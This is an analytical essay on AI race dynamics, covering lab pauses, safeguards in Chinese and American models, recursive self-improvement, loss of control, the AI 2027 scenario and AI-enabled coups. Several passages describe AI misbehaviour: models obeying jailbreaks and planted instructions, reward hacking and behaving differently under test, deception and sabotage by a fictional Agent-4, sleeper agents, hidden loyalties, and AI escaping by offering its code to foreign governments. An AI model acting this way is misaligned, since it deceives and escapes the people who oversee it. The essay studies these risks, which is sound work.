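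There are reasons to discount the pauses, though. The company that says it made a sacrifice by pausing also wants credit for it. OpenAI's model had just broken into another firm's systems, so carrying on as before would have risked lawsuits, investigations and the loss of customers. OpenAI kept selling its existing models throughout, and began to release Astra itself in early September with restrictions on its cyber abilities. Several companies slowed down within a few weeks of each other, so each gave up less by doing so. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that on 12 September Altman called on the industry to put egos and competition aside and hinted at a coordinated plan, as one would expect if he had found that being careful alone put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

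OpenAI's pauses show that a company will stop after an embarrassing accident, but they reveal much less about whether it would stop because of a warning alone. Anthropic's six-week delay might be better evidence of that, because the company says it decided on the delay independently of any safety incident, according to InfoCom, which cites a TechCrunch article. If Anthropic acted out of caution about what the next models might do, then a leading laboratory gave up six weeks because of a danger that had not yet materialised.

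### Are Chinese laboratories less careful?

China regulates the release of AI services more tightly than the United States does at the federal level. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government. These rules mainly concern what chatbots tell people, especially about politics. The government can use them to delay a product, but a model that passes a test of its political answers may still be good at hacking.

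Chinese organizations have also worked on catastrophic risks. In July 2025 the consultancy Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models, with "red lines" that no system should cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. It takes a similar approach to the American companies' policies, but it does not bind DeepSeek or Moonshot.

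Independent tests have found weaker safeguards in Chinese models. When CAISI used a common technique for getting around refusals in September 2025, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also twelve times as likely as those built on American models to follow hostile instructions planted in the material they were working on. CAISI has an obvious national interest in the comparison, and these models are now more than a year old, but the difference is too large to be explained by the choice of questions. Weak safeguards also matter more in open models, because developers cannot add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded.

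The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades AI companies on their policies, research and disclosures. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received grades in the C range. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.AI and Alibaba were in the D range, but so were Meta and xAI, two rich American companies, so nationality doesn't explain the divide. The index depends heavily on what companies publish, so it may penalise a careful company that publishes little.

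Chinese laboratories have published less about safety than the best American ones, even though Beijing has no visible crash programme, which makes it hard to attribute carelessness to a race between governments. The Chinese laboratories are short of chips and money, so it is harder for them to adopt a precaution that takes a fifth of the compute. Any company trying to catch up would face that pressure, including one in California.

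Chinese companies may also be more accident-prone than they look. OpenAI's failures are public largely because OpenAI described them. A laboratory that monitors its agents less closely will find and report fewer escapes, so the number of known incidents is a poor measure of which country is more careful.

### Which competition matters?

People who say that "the race" makes developers careless may mean competition between countries, competition between American companies, or pressure from investors. All three reward speed, but they call for different remedies. An agreement with Beijing would do little to stop two San Francisco companies from racing each other to a release. A law could bind both companies, but it would do little about pressure from investors who want a return.

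The companies' own documents suggest that competitive pressure comes mainly from other companies. OpenAI's clause refers to "another frontier AI developer" and Anthropic's appendix to "competitors", without naming a country. The size of the leads also suggests this, since a six-week delay would use up about a quarter of a six-month lead over China but could let an American rival take first place.

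Rivalry between countries also bears some blame, because it helps to prevent federal regulation, and it may matter more in future. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and Greg Brockman discuss commercial and national competition separately. They credit commercial competition with driving progress, widening choice and preventing a concentration of power, and observe that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. If governments start to direct AI development, a laboratory may come under pressure from a defence ministry that has no interest in who leads the market.

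Pressure from investors is hard to separate from pressure from competitors, because investors care about a company's position in the market. But they would want even a monopolist to move quickly, since idle data centres cost money and a model in testing earns nothing. Investor pressure should be strongest at OpenAI and Anthropic, which need outside capital, and weaker at Google and Meta, which can pay for AI from their other businesses. Meta's poor safety grade suggests that a company can neglect safety even when it doesn't depend on raising its next round of funding.

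The best evidence would be internal documents, such as launch memos, budget requests and messages about shortened tests, which would show whom managers were worried about. A court or a congressional committee could demand them. Without them, researchers could check what happened just before companies cut their testing time. Cuts soon after a strong Chinese release such as Kimi K3 would suggest that the rivalry between countries was responsible, while cuts after an American rival's release, or just before a share sale, would suggest pressure from domestic competition or investors. Outsiders would need to know how long each model spent in testing, which developers could publish without revealing any secrets.

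The American rule on rented chips offers a natural experiment. If it widens the gap with China after February 2027, fear of Chinese competition should ease while competition among American companies stays about the same. If all the leading American laboratories then tested their models for longer and delayed more releases, that would suggest that China had been the main pressure. If they kept releasing models as quickly as before, that would suggest that the main pressure came from competition with each other or from investors. The comparison would be imperfect because new laws, the White House accord or another accident could also slow the companies down.

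OpenAI has promised to tell the public if it ever relaxes its safeguards because of a competitor. It would be hard to do that without revealing whether the competitor is Chinese or American.

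## Would the first country to build superintelligence dominate, or lose control of it?

Developers who shorten their safety tests to beat a rival are assuming that being first is worth the risk. Being first brings little benefit with most technologies, because other countries can buy or copy what the first one made. Superintelligence might be different, because a small lead could grow during an intelligence explosion until no rival could catch up. That lead would only help a country that could control what it had built. Even then, whether it gave the country a decisive strategic advantage would depend on how strongly AI accelerated its own development, how long the country could keep its discoveries secret, and how quickly it could turn them into weapons.

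### The case for winning first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for dominance in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to automate AI research and produce superintelligence about a year after AGI, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum. The superintelligence's owner could set its billions of automated scientists and engineers to work on weapons, and might make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

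Aschenbrenner's example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, well dug in and at least as large as the American-led coalition. The coalition beat it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 292 troops and 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks. He puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if the intelligence explosion is fast.

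He doesn't think nuclear weapons would protect the loser. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile that still launched. The leader's economy might also grow by tens of percent a year. If it grew by 30% a year for a decade while the rival's grew by 3%, its size relative to the rival's would increase about tenfold.

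Aschenbrenner also wants a lead for safety reasons, because developers might have to slow down for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure they could trust their systems. A country only two months ahead could not do that without losing its lead. He considers a treaty too unstable to help, because each side would be tempted to break it and race to build superintelligence. In his plan, the democracies win the race, and the United States then uses its position to enforce safety rules on everyone else.

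Dario Amodei proposed a more diplomatic version in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under his "entente" strategy, a coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly while keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. In January 2025 he added that a temporary lead might become a lasting one, since AI can help make better AI. His September 2026 call for guardrails and slower development is compatible with this strategy if the purpose of a lead is to allow time for caution, but the lead would have to be long enough for that.

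### How a four-month lead could grow

Suppose that a leader four months ahead builds an AI that speeds up its research, while the follower continues at the ordinary pace. The follower needs four months to reach the point where the acceleration began. By then, a leader working at twice the ordinary speed has made 8 months of ordinary progress, and one working at ten times the speed has made 40. The general formula is

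gap = leader's speed × delay

where the delay is the time before the follower has an AI as good as the one that started the acceleration. Theft or copying can shorten it.

| Delay before the follower has the same AI | Gap at double speed | Gap at ten times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 months | 40 months |
| 2 months | 4 months | 20 months |
| 1 month | 2 months | 10 months |
| 1 week | About half a month | About 2 months |

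At double speed, a theft after one month would leave the leader only two months ahead, half the lead it had before the acceleration. At ten times the speed, it would still be ten months ahead.

A country with fewer chips gains less from stealing a model because it can run fewer copies of it. If the thief's research then moves at four times the normal speed and the leader's at ten times, the gap between them grows by six months of ordinary progress every month. A 10-month gap at the time of the theft would be 28 months three months later. America's advantage in computing power could therefore matter even more during an intelligence explosion than it does now.

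However, compounding doesn't give the leader more time for caution. Once the follower has the same AI and enough chips to work at the same speed, it is still four months behind on the calendar, whether the leader made 8 or 40 months of ordinary progress in that time. If the leader stopped to check its systems, the follower would catch up in four months. A six-month delay of the kind Aschenbrenner describes would put the follower two months ahead. If the follower had stolen the model after one month, the leader could stop for only one month before losing its lead.

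### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good thought that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably cause an intelligence explosion. But new ideas may get harder to find faster than machines get better at finding them. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculated how strong the feedback from AI improving AI would have to be for progress to keep accelerating with no increase in human researchers, computing power or other outside inputs. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and reserve "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical extreme in which capabilities become infinite in a finite time.

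In their model, acceleration sustains itself when

r × a × b > 1

The first term, r, is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so r is about 1. The second, a, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third, b, is the number of points that models gain when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale). It is roughly 6.5. The condition holds if a is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

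Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not conclusively shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 thought Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% a point, which gives the feedback a strength of 0.56, a little over half the strength it needs. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated their gains, so the true figure is probably lower, but they also think it is rising.

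This result is reassuring but fragile, because the estimates of algorithmic progress that they collected go as high as tenfold a year. If that figure is right and research effort has still only tripled, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point, which a fourfold gain would exceed. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a survey of technical workers, would be about 4% a point and fall short on either estimate. Whether an intelligence explosion has begun thus depends on the rate of algorithmic progress and the size of the gain, neither of which anyone outside the laboratories can measure well.

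Feedback too weak to sustain itself can still widen a lead. In the same model, if training compute stays constant, feedback of 0.56 would eventually make algorithmic progress about 2.3 times as fast as it would be without feedback (1/(1 − 0.56)), which is close to the doubled speed in the four-month example.

The companies' own figures show a rapid increase in the use of AI for research. Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company previewed its coding agent, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An OpenAI chart posted by Simon Willison (2026) shows that the company's median researcher went from spending almost nothing on AI per day in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. But more code and spending don't necessarily mean more discoveries.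 A better measure is Anthropic's comparison of Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, while models from 2025 did so 50% of the time.

METR, a research organisation that measures AI models' abilities, ran a more direct test using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Over 82 steps, contributors had made training 33 times faster, and METR estimated that a further 1% speedup took a person about 16 hours. It then gave six AI models the highly optimised code and a budget of up to $10,000. The models made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that helps pick apples, and considers the common view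 that AI is taking only the low-hanging fruit of research. If that view is right, automation might bring a burst of progress that soon fades.

A shortage of chips could have the same effect. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that American laboratories will soon have automated workforces of hundreds of thousands, but those workers will need chips both to run and to conduct experiments. Local opposition also slows the construction of data centres, and caused at least 20 American projects to collapse in the first three months of 2026. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute (the combined effect of more chips and better algorithms) would triple by 2029, and specialist forecasters gave 8%.

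METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by two of the economists behind the feedback model, nevertheless does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration, because the evidence for each possible bottleneck isn't overwhelming. That is fair, but the current evidence fits a modest speed-up much better than a tenfold one. At ten times its recent pace, the frontier on Epoch's index would be rising by about 140 points a year.

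### Could the leader use its lead to dominate?

Even a 40-month lead would at first consist mostly of software and ideas. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that a country could use them to conquer a nuclear power. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection produced with RAND, he argues that the leader would need either to destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or to block nearly every one that survived, and he thinks neither is likely.

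A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stockpiles at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to work, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. If an attack had just 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9% chance of working, the chance that all of them would work is only 37%. A real plan could include backups, but its designers would be guessing at the odds, and a single surviving missile could destroy a city.

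The defender can also make the attacker's task harder. It can add decoys, disconnect its weapons from outside networks, or move submarines into large lakes where enemy hunters can't reach them. If the attacker had perfect missile defence, the defender could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country ahead of time. Fearon points out that smugglers already move huge quantities of drugs past determined governments. Great wealth wouldn't solve the attacker's problem either. The United States hasn't persuaded North Korea to give up its nuclear programme, even though North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7% as many people.

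These countermeasures take time, which is the strongest point in Aschenbrenner's favour. An AI that found a weakness in a rival's defences might exploit it before the rival understood the danger. But the attacker would also need time to build and test millions of drones or interceptors, so physical delays mostly favour a country that already has a nuclear deterrent. Hacking is the main exception because it doesn't need new factories. Fearon answers that an attack on command systems would probably have only a temporary effect, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

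He accepts that AI could decide smaller conflicts. Better targeting, for example, might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A country that could both blind its enemy's forces and protect its own networks would have a large advantage in a conventional war. The other side would suffer a serious defeat, but the winner would still be far from able to impose its will on all rivals.

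Fearon has no good answer to the possibility that an AI could brainwash enemy leaders. He treats such powers as fanciful and asks how anyone can usefully define an intelligence we cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, and compare people who speculate about superintelligent warfare to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. They are right that nobody can rule out such an advantage, but this doesn't make it likely enough to justify a race. As Fearon also argues, if AI could give its owner godlike powers, racing for them would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with them.

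A country might find a monopoly on superintelligence as hard to keep as to use. In a passage in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, the technology writer Dan Wang observes that Chinese laboratories are close enough behind to follow an American superintelligence with their own, and that the United States couldn't keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. That monopoly lasted from 1945 to 1949, and Soviet spies helped end it. Even while it lasted, the United States could not dictate to Moscow, which blockaded West Berlin in 1948.

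The analogy has limits, which the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also sets out to examine. An atomic bomb doesn't help its owner design a better one, so the American lead didn't compound. On the other hand, a country that stole the plans for a bomb still had to find uranium and build reactors, while a stolen AI model can run on any large enough set of suitable chips.

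Aschenbrenner thought that espionage could cancel the American lead. In 2024 he predicted that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months unless laboratories improved their security, as Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) reports. The 24 months ended in June 2026. The White House's accusations against Moonshot that July concerned distillation and banned chips, neither of which shows that a Chinese spy had taken an American laboratory's algorithms. Spies try to hide their thefts, so the lack of a public case doesn't prove him wrong.

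The leading country would also have to persuade its own institutions to use what it had invented. Fearon notes that even a brilliant weapon design depends on factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. Businesses have been slow to make use of even the AI already on sale. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. An army under threat would probably move faster, but its suppliers would face many of the same obstacles.

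A lead of a few months would be unlikely to let either superpower conquer the other. It could still bring large profits, better intelligence gathering and an advantage in a regional war, which is enough to tempt governments to race. Conquest would be harder to rule out if one country had a much longer lead, went through a rapid intelligence explosion and kept its rival from stealing the technology.

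### How the winner could lose control

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race: defeat, war and losing control of the AI. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races, though uncertainty about the strength of a rival's AI could make war more likely. Losing control is a new danger, and people who argue that the leader would dominate leave it out whenever they treat the leader's AI as a weapon that simply does what its owner wants.

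During reinforcement learning, capable models often find unintended ways to earn their reward. Developers also learn little from the training about why a model behaves well. A model whose goal is to help people and one whose goal is a high score might act alike until the second had a chance to get its score another way. Tests may not reveal the difference, because frontier models can often recognise tests and sometimes behave differently during them.

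A misaligned superintelligence could be dangerous without being conscious or hating anyone. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and power, and harder for a system that has been switched off. Such a system might therefore resist correction and take resources that people need. It could spread copies of itself over the internet or persuade its operators to leave it running. Lukas Gloor, a researcher quoted by Rendall and colleagues, suggests that it could also send its code to foreign governments with a promise to help them dominate the world. A government losing the race might be tempted to accept, so the rivalry could help a system escape.

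Loss of control would be permanent because the AI would prevent people from reversing it. People could go extinct, or survive without any real say over their future.

Nobody knows how likely this is. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, although a system that seeks power won't necessarily succeed in taking it. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence that year and found it hard to be extremely confident either that the danger was large or that it didn't exist. The breaches of 2026 have since shown that AI agents will break rules to complete a task, but the developers were able to stop them, so the breaches don't show that agents can keep power once people notice.

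Rendall and colleagues also question whether Washington would use a lead for safety, as Aschenbrenner hoped. He wrote in 2024, before the Trump administration made dominance its stated aim while showing little concern about alignment. But any administration that fears an intelligence explosion in China will always have a reason to postpone its own pause for another month, and one month could matter a great deal during such an explosion.

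### The two endings of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes how such a choice might arise inside an AI laboratory. An American company, OpenBrain, automates its research with a series of AI agents. China steals the weights of one of them, and its leading company is only about two months behind when OpenBrain's researchers find suggestive but inconclusive evidence that the newest agent, Agent-4, is deceiving them. A committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the scenario follows both possible decisions.

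| Decision | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| How to respond to the warning signs | Keep using Agent-4 and train it until the signs disappear | Restrict it, investigate, and shut it down after confirming the deception |
| Who investigates | Mainly OpenBrain's own overstretched staff | Outside experts as well |
| What to build next | Agent-5, which Agent-4 secretly designs to serve its own aims | Safer models whose written reasoning people can follow |
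| How to stay ahead of China | Continue at full speed | Give OpenBrain the computing power of other American companies |

In the race ending, Agent-5 gains the government's trust and spreads through the economy and the military. It makes a sham peace with its Chinese counterpart, and the AIs later kill most of humanity with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the Americans regain control, build an aligned superintelligence and reach a settlement with China that leaves the United States dominant. A small committee then holds extraordinary power, which is a problem even though the AI is aligned.

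OpenBrain has the same lead over China when both endings begin. The endings diverge because the committee in one acts on incomplete evidence, while the committee in the other waits for proof, which its AI can conceal. The slowdown also depends on extra computing power, because a two-month lead would otherwise allow only a two-month pause.

The second ending also depends on a good deal of luck. The warning signs have to appear before Agent-4 can escape, and the researchers have to find, within months, an alignment method that works. Without both, the cautious committee could have lost control too. Although the scenario is fiction and isn't evidence of how likely each ending is, it shows that a lead helps only if somebody is willing to give some of it up.

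### Could alignment turn out to be manageable?

Aschenbrenner thinks aligning superhuman AI is a difficult technical problem but probably solvable. He suggests devoting a large share of computing power to alignment research during the intelligence explosion. If automated researchers can invent better training methods, they might also invent better ways to detect deception or keep a model obedient. The acceleration that makes AI dangerous would then also speed up safety research, and a leader might need to pause for only a few weeks.

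The problem with this hope is that the results are hard to check. Cunningham and colleagues expect rapid acceleration to come first in narrow tasks whose results are easy to verify, such as software and mathematics. A computer can measure whether a new algorithm trains a model faster. It is much harder to measure whether a model would stay obedient if it had the power to disobey, since a mistaken test could be fatal. Automated research might therefore improve AI's abilities before it improves people's control over AI. A misaligned AI researcher could also sabotage the work, as Agent-4 does in the scenario.

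People would have less time to catch such errors. If research ran at ten times its ordinary speed, a laboratory's models would advance by ten months of ordinary progress during a month-long audit. Anthropic warns in *When AI builds itself* that how people secure and monitor AI systems will matter much more once those systems can fully build their own successors. Developers could use automated auditors to keep up with automated researchers, but someone would still have to establish that the auditors were trustworthy.

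A working method for controlling superintelligence would be valuable to both countries, because neither has an interest in the other losing control. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing such methods, and point out that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. AI developers may find sharing harder than the nuclear powers did, because a technique that makes an AI follow instructions reliably also makes it a better worker, soldier and researcher, whereas a lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful.

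## What would a world with a few controllers of frontier AI look like?

Developers may learn to control superintelligence without any country being able to conquer the others with it. A handful of companies or governments could then own the most capable systems for years, and everyone else would use them on the owners' terms. A small version of this arrangement appeared in the United States in 2026, with models unusually good at hacking.

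### Who could use Claude Mythos

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. By June about 200 organisations had access, including the US government, according to NDTV Profit's *Explained*. Anthropic then released the next generation in two forms. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, was available only to Glasswing partners. OpenAI took a similar approach in September, when it began to release GPT-6 Astra with restrictions on its cyber abilities.

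On 12 June, three days after the release of Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including the company's own employees. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as a "deemed export", even if nothing leaves the country. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

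The government acted because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that eight other models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had good reason to play the problem down because it was losing money every day, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

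Americans regained access to the stronger model first. On 26 June the US government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5, Fortune (2026) reports. Fable became available again worldwide on 1 July, while Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for Glasswing's foreign partners.

OpenAI faced similar pressure the same month. A new executive order had set up voluntary government reviews of frontier models, and officials asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at first. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, Altman told his staff the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* quotes him as saying he did not mind extensive safety tests but disliked "the idea of the government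 picking the customers".

It remains unclear how export law applies to frontier models. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that the law was designed for things that cross borders, whereas the weights of these models stay on American servers and foreign users only rent access. He also expects companies to become gatekeepers, because somebody has to vet users and detect misuse. That gives a few firms a public duty that may conflict with their need to sell.

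### Three ways to run it

A few American companies could keep controlling frontier AI much as they did in the summer of 2026. Each would sell a restricted model to the public and a stronger one to trusted customers. The government would test new models before release and could block them. Anthropic has already promised officials earlier access to its models and safeguards, and says the government should be able to stop unsafe releases under a clear, fair process set out in law.

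Alternatively, Washington could combine the companies' chips and researchers in one national project. It might nationalise the laboratories, or leave them privately owned and direct the work through defence contracts. Officials would then decide who used the best systems, and civilians would probably get older or weaker versions. In 2024, a congressional commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" of roughly this kind but left the details open.

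In a US-China duopoly, each country would have one such centre of control. The two governments could remain rivals and still agree that nobody else should have frontier systems, as the nuclear powers did when they backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other countries would have to choose one supplier or try to buy from both.

There is no sharp line between private and state control. If officials can approve every customer and veto every release, they have much of the power they would have over a national project, even though the state owns no shares in the company.

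### Why so few developers can afford the frontier

The research organisation Forethought expects the number of frontier AI developers to shrink. Its paper *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost more than $1 billion by the start of 2027, and suggests that data centres could cost hundreds of billions. Frontier AI has many features of a natural monopoly, a business in which the initial investment is enormous but each extra customer is cheap to serve.

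Suppose each developer has to spend $100 billion on a generation of models, and the whole market brings in $250 billion after the cost of running them. Two developers with equal shares would make $125 billion each and cover their costs. If a third joined, each would get about $83 billion and lose money. If the next generation cost three times as much while the market only doubled, only one developer could cover its costs. Real companies would not divide the market equally, and price competition would shrink it, so some developers could start losing money sooner.

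Chips and electricity have the same effect, because few sites have enough power for a frontier training run. In an intelligence explosion, the leading company could also widen its lead over the others.

These pressures point to fewer developers, but not necessarily to one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that a second developer has a reason to enter whenever revenue is more than double the cost of training. Competition may also produce enough new ideas to make up for the duplicated effort, and American antitrust law works against monopolies. More efficient algorithms, distillation and open models also help followers. As of April 2025, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had ever held first place on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions. Fifteen months later Moonshot, with far less capital, was about five months behind on Epoch's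 index. High costs seem to limit the number of leaders without leaving followers far behind.

### The case for a small group

Fewer developers should mean less pressure to cut corners, as Armstrong and colleagues' model usually predicts. It also means fewer separate attempts at something dangerous. If each of five developers had an independent 5% chance of losing control of its AI, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 23%. Laboratories use similar methods and might make the same mistakes, which would bring the combined risk closer to 5%. Even so, the least careful of five developers is likely to be less careful than a typical one.

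A small group of companies is also easier to inspect. A government can place technical staff in three companies and learn how each one tests its models, but it could not realistically do this with several hundred. If the United States and China ever wanted to check each other's laboratories, having fewer of them would make that easier.

Finally, restricted access can keep dangerous abilities away from criminals for a time. Glasswing gave its members about two months with a Mythos model before the public got Fable. How long restrictions work depends on how soon someone else offers the same ability without them. In October, the best open model was six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber score, which is long enough to repair a lot of software. The June ban probably gave much less time, because older, publicly available models could already do what had alarmed the government.

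### How a small group could use AI to seize power

Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out decrees, and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them can refuse. Forethought's report on coups describes three ways advanced AI could remove that check. It assumes AI systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, which today's models do not.

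A leader could replace people with AI workers that obey only him. For example, an army might rush to buy robot soldiers because a rival power is doing the same. The president might argue that the robots should obey him because he is commander-in-chief, and the developers might train them to follow both the law and the president without settling which comes first. If he gave an illegal order months later, the robots could carry it out. He would not need to automate the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

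Hidden loyalties would work more like espionage. In one scenario, the head of an AI company replaces his engineers with obedient AI systems and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation then passes the loyalty on to its successor. The army eventually buys military systems descended from these models and tests them carefully, but by then they are good enough at deception to pass. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it, but those deceptions are basic and easy to discover. At present, many people at a laboratory would also have to help create a hidden loyalty or ignore it.

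A small group could also keep the best AI for itself. It might hack some of the army's robots and turn them against the government, or use automated factories to build weapons without a workforce that could raise the alarm. Even without robots, it could have better political strategists, propagandists and lawyers than everyone else combined, and use them to win elections and then weaken the institutions that limit its power. Exclusive access would also make the other two methods easier, because outside auditors with weaker AI would struggle to find a hidden loyalty.

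The secret factory is the least convincing of these routes. Making weapons takes materials, electricity and test sites, which other people would probably notice. Fearon's objection to a disarming nuclear strike also applies to some extent, since plotters could not rehearse a complicated plan in full. But a coup is a smaller task than defeating a nuclear power, because plotters mainly have to paralyse their own side for a few days. If they relied on loyal robots already in the army, they would need no secrecy until they gave the illegal order.

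People plotting a coup could also be wrong about whether their AI is loyal to them. A misaligned system that only pretended to obey might help them take power and then take it from them, so a coup could lead to a loss of human control over AI.

Forethought proposes a different safeguard for each route, though each has weaknesses.

| Danger | Proposed safeguard | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Robot soldiers obey one leader | Orders go through several officers, and the AI refuses illegal ones | Authorities may disagree about what is legal in a crisis |
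| AI has a hidden loyalty | Independent auditors examine the model, its training data and the code | The developer's AI may be much better than the auditors' |
| One developer compromises the whole army | The military uses AI from several independent developers | One developer may be far ahead of the rest |
| A few people hack military systems | Defenders use the strongest AI to secure them before deployment | The same AI can find weaknesses for an attacker |
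| A few people monopolise the best AI | Developers share it with auditors, legislators and other officials | Wider access makes theft and misuse easier |

Laboratories would also need security against their own chief executives, who can now demand almost anything from their staff. A determined leader could remove many of these protections. Forethought accepts this, but expects that removing them would take time, attract attention and threaten other powerful people. It also thinks that many would-be dictators are opportunists who might never try to seize power unless they already had the means. That seems plausible, and it favours setting the rules before anybody knows who would benefit from breaking them.

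### Should the West have one AGI project or several?

Forethought concluded in 2024, with very little confidence, that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good. A merger would end most of the racing between Western laboratories, but regulation could reduce it without a merger. A merger would also lose the benefits of competition. Rivals scrutinise each other's systems, and some publish safety research to look more responsible than the rest.

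The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A project with all the West's chips might move faster and build a lead that would later let it proceed more cautiously. It might equally become slow and bureaucratic, or prompt China to centralise its own laboratories. In the worst case, China might blockade Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from, to hold the project back. Politicians who had set up a project to beat China would also find it awkward to pause it halfway through. The effect on security is uncertain too, because a single laboratory is easier to guard but is a much more valuable target for spies.

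Forethought is more confident about the effect on power. A sole developer would have no competitor skilled enough to expose its misconduct, and no commercial reason to offer its best systems to anyone else. It would also work so closely with the government that neither could do much to check the other. Lawmakers could write limits into its charter, but a monopoly that powerful might ignore them.

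The strength of this argument depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control. The researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and say that many people put it higher. Someone who thinks it is 50% might accept a greater danger of dictatorship in return for fewer attempts to build superintelligence. The argument also depends on how competent the government is. Those who favour one project often doubt that Washington can regulate several companies properly, but Washington would have to run the project. That is harder than regulating companies, so it seems reckless to give Washington the job if those doubts are right.

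There are compromises between the two. A single body could train the basic models and test their safety, while private companies adapted them and sold the results. Or the leading company could remain private but be required to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. Either plan would limit the leader's advantage without starting uncontrolled competition.

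The events of June 2026 weaken the claim that nationalisation is inevitable. Washington got a say in who used the most capable models without taking over a laboratory, which fits Forethought's view that the government can be closely involved without centralising development. But they also weaken the case for relying on several companies to keep power divided, because two competing laboratories are not independent centres of power if one official can stop both. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order to Anthropic and, according to The Decoder, phoned Altman to warn him against releasing GPT-5.6 before more agencies had agreed.

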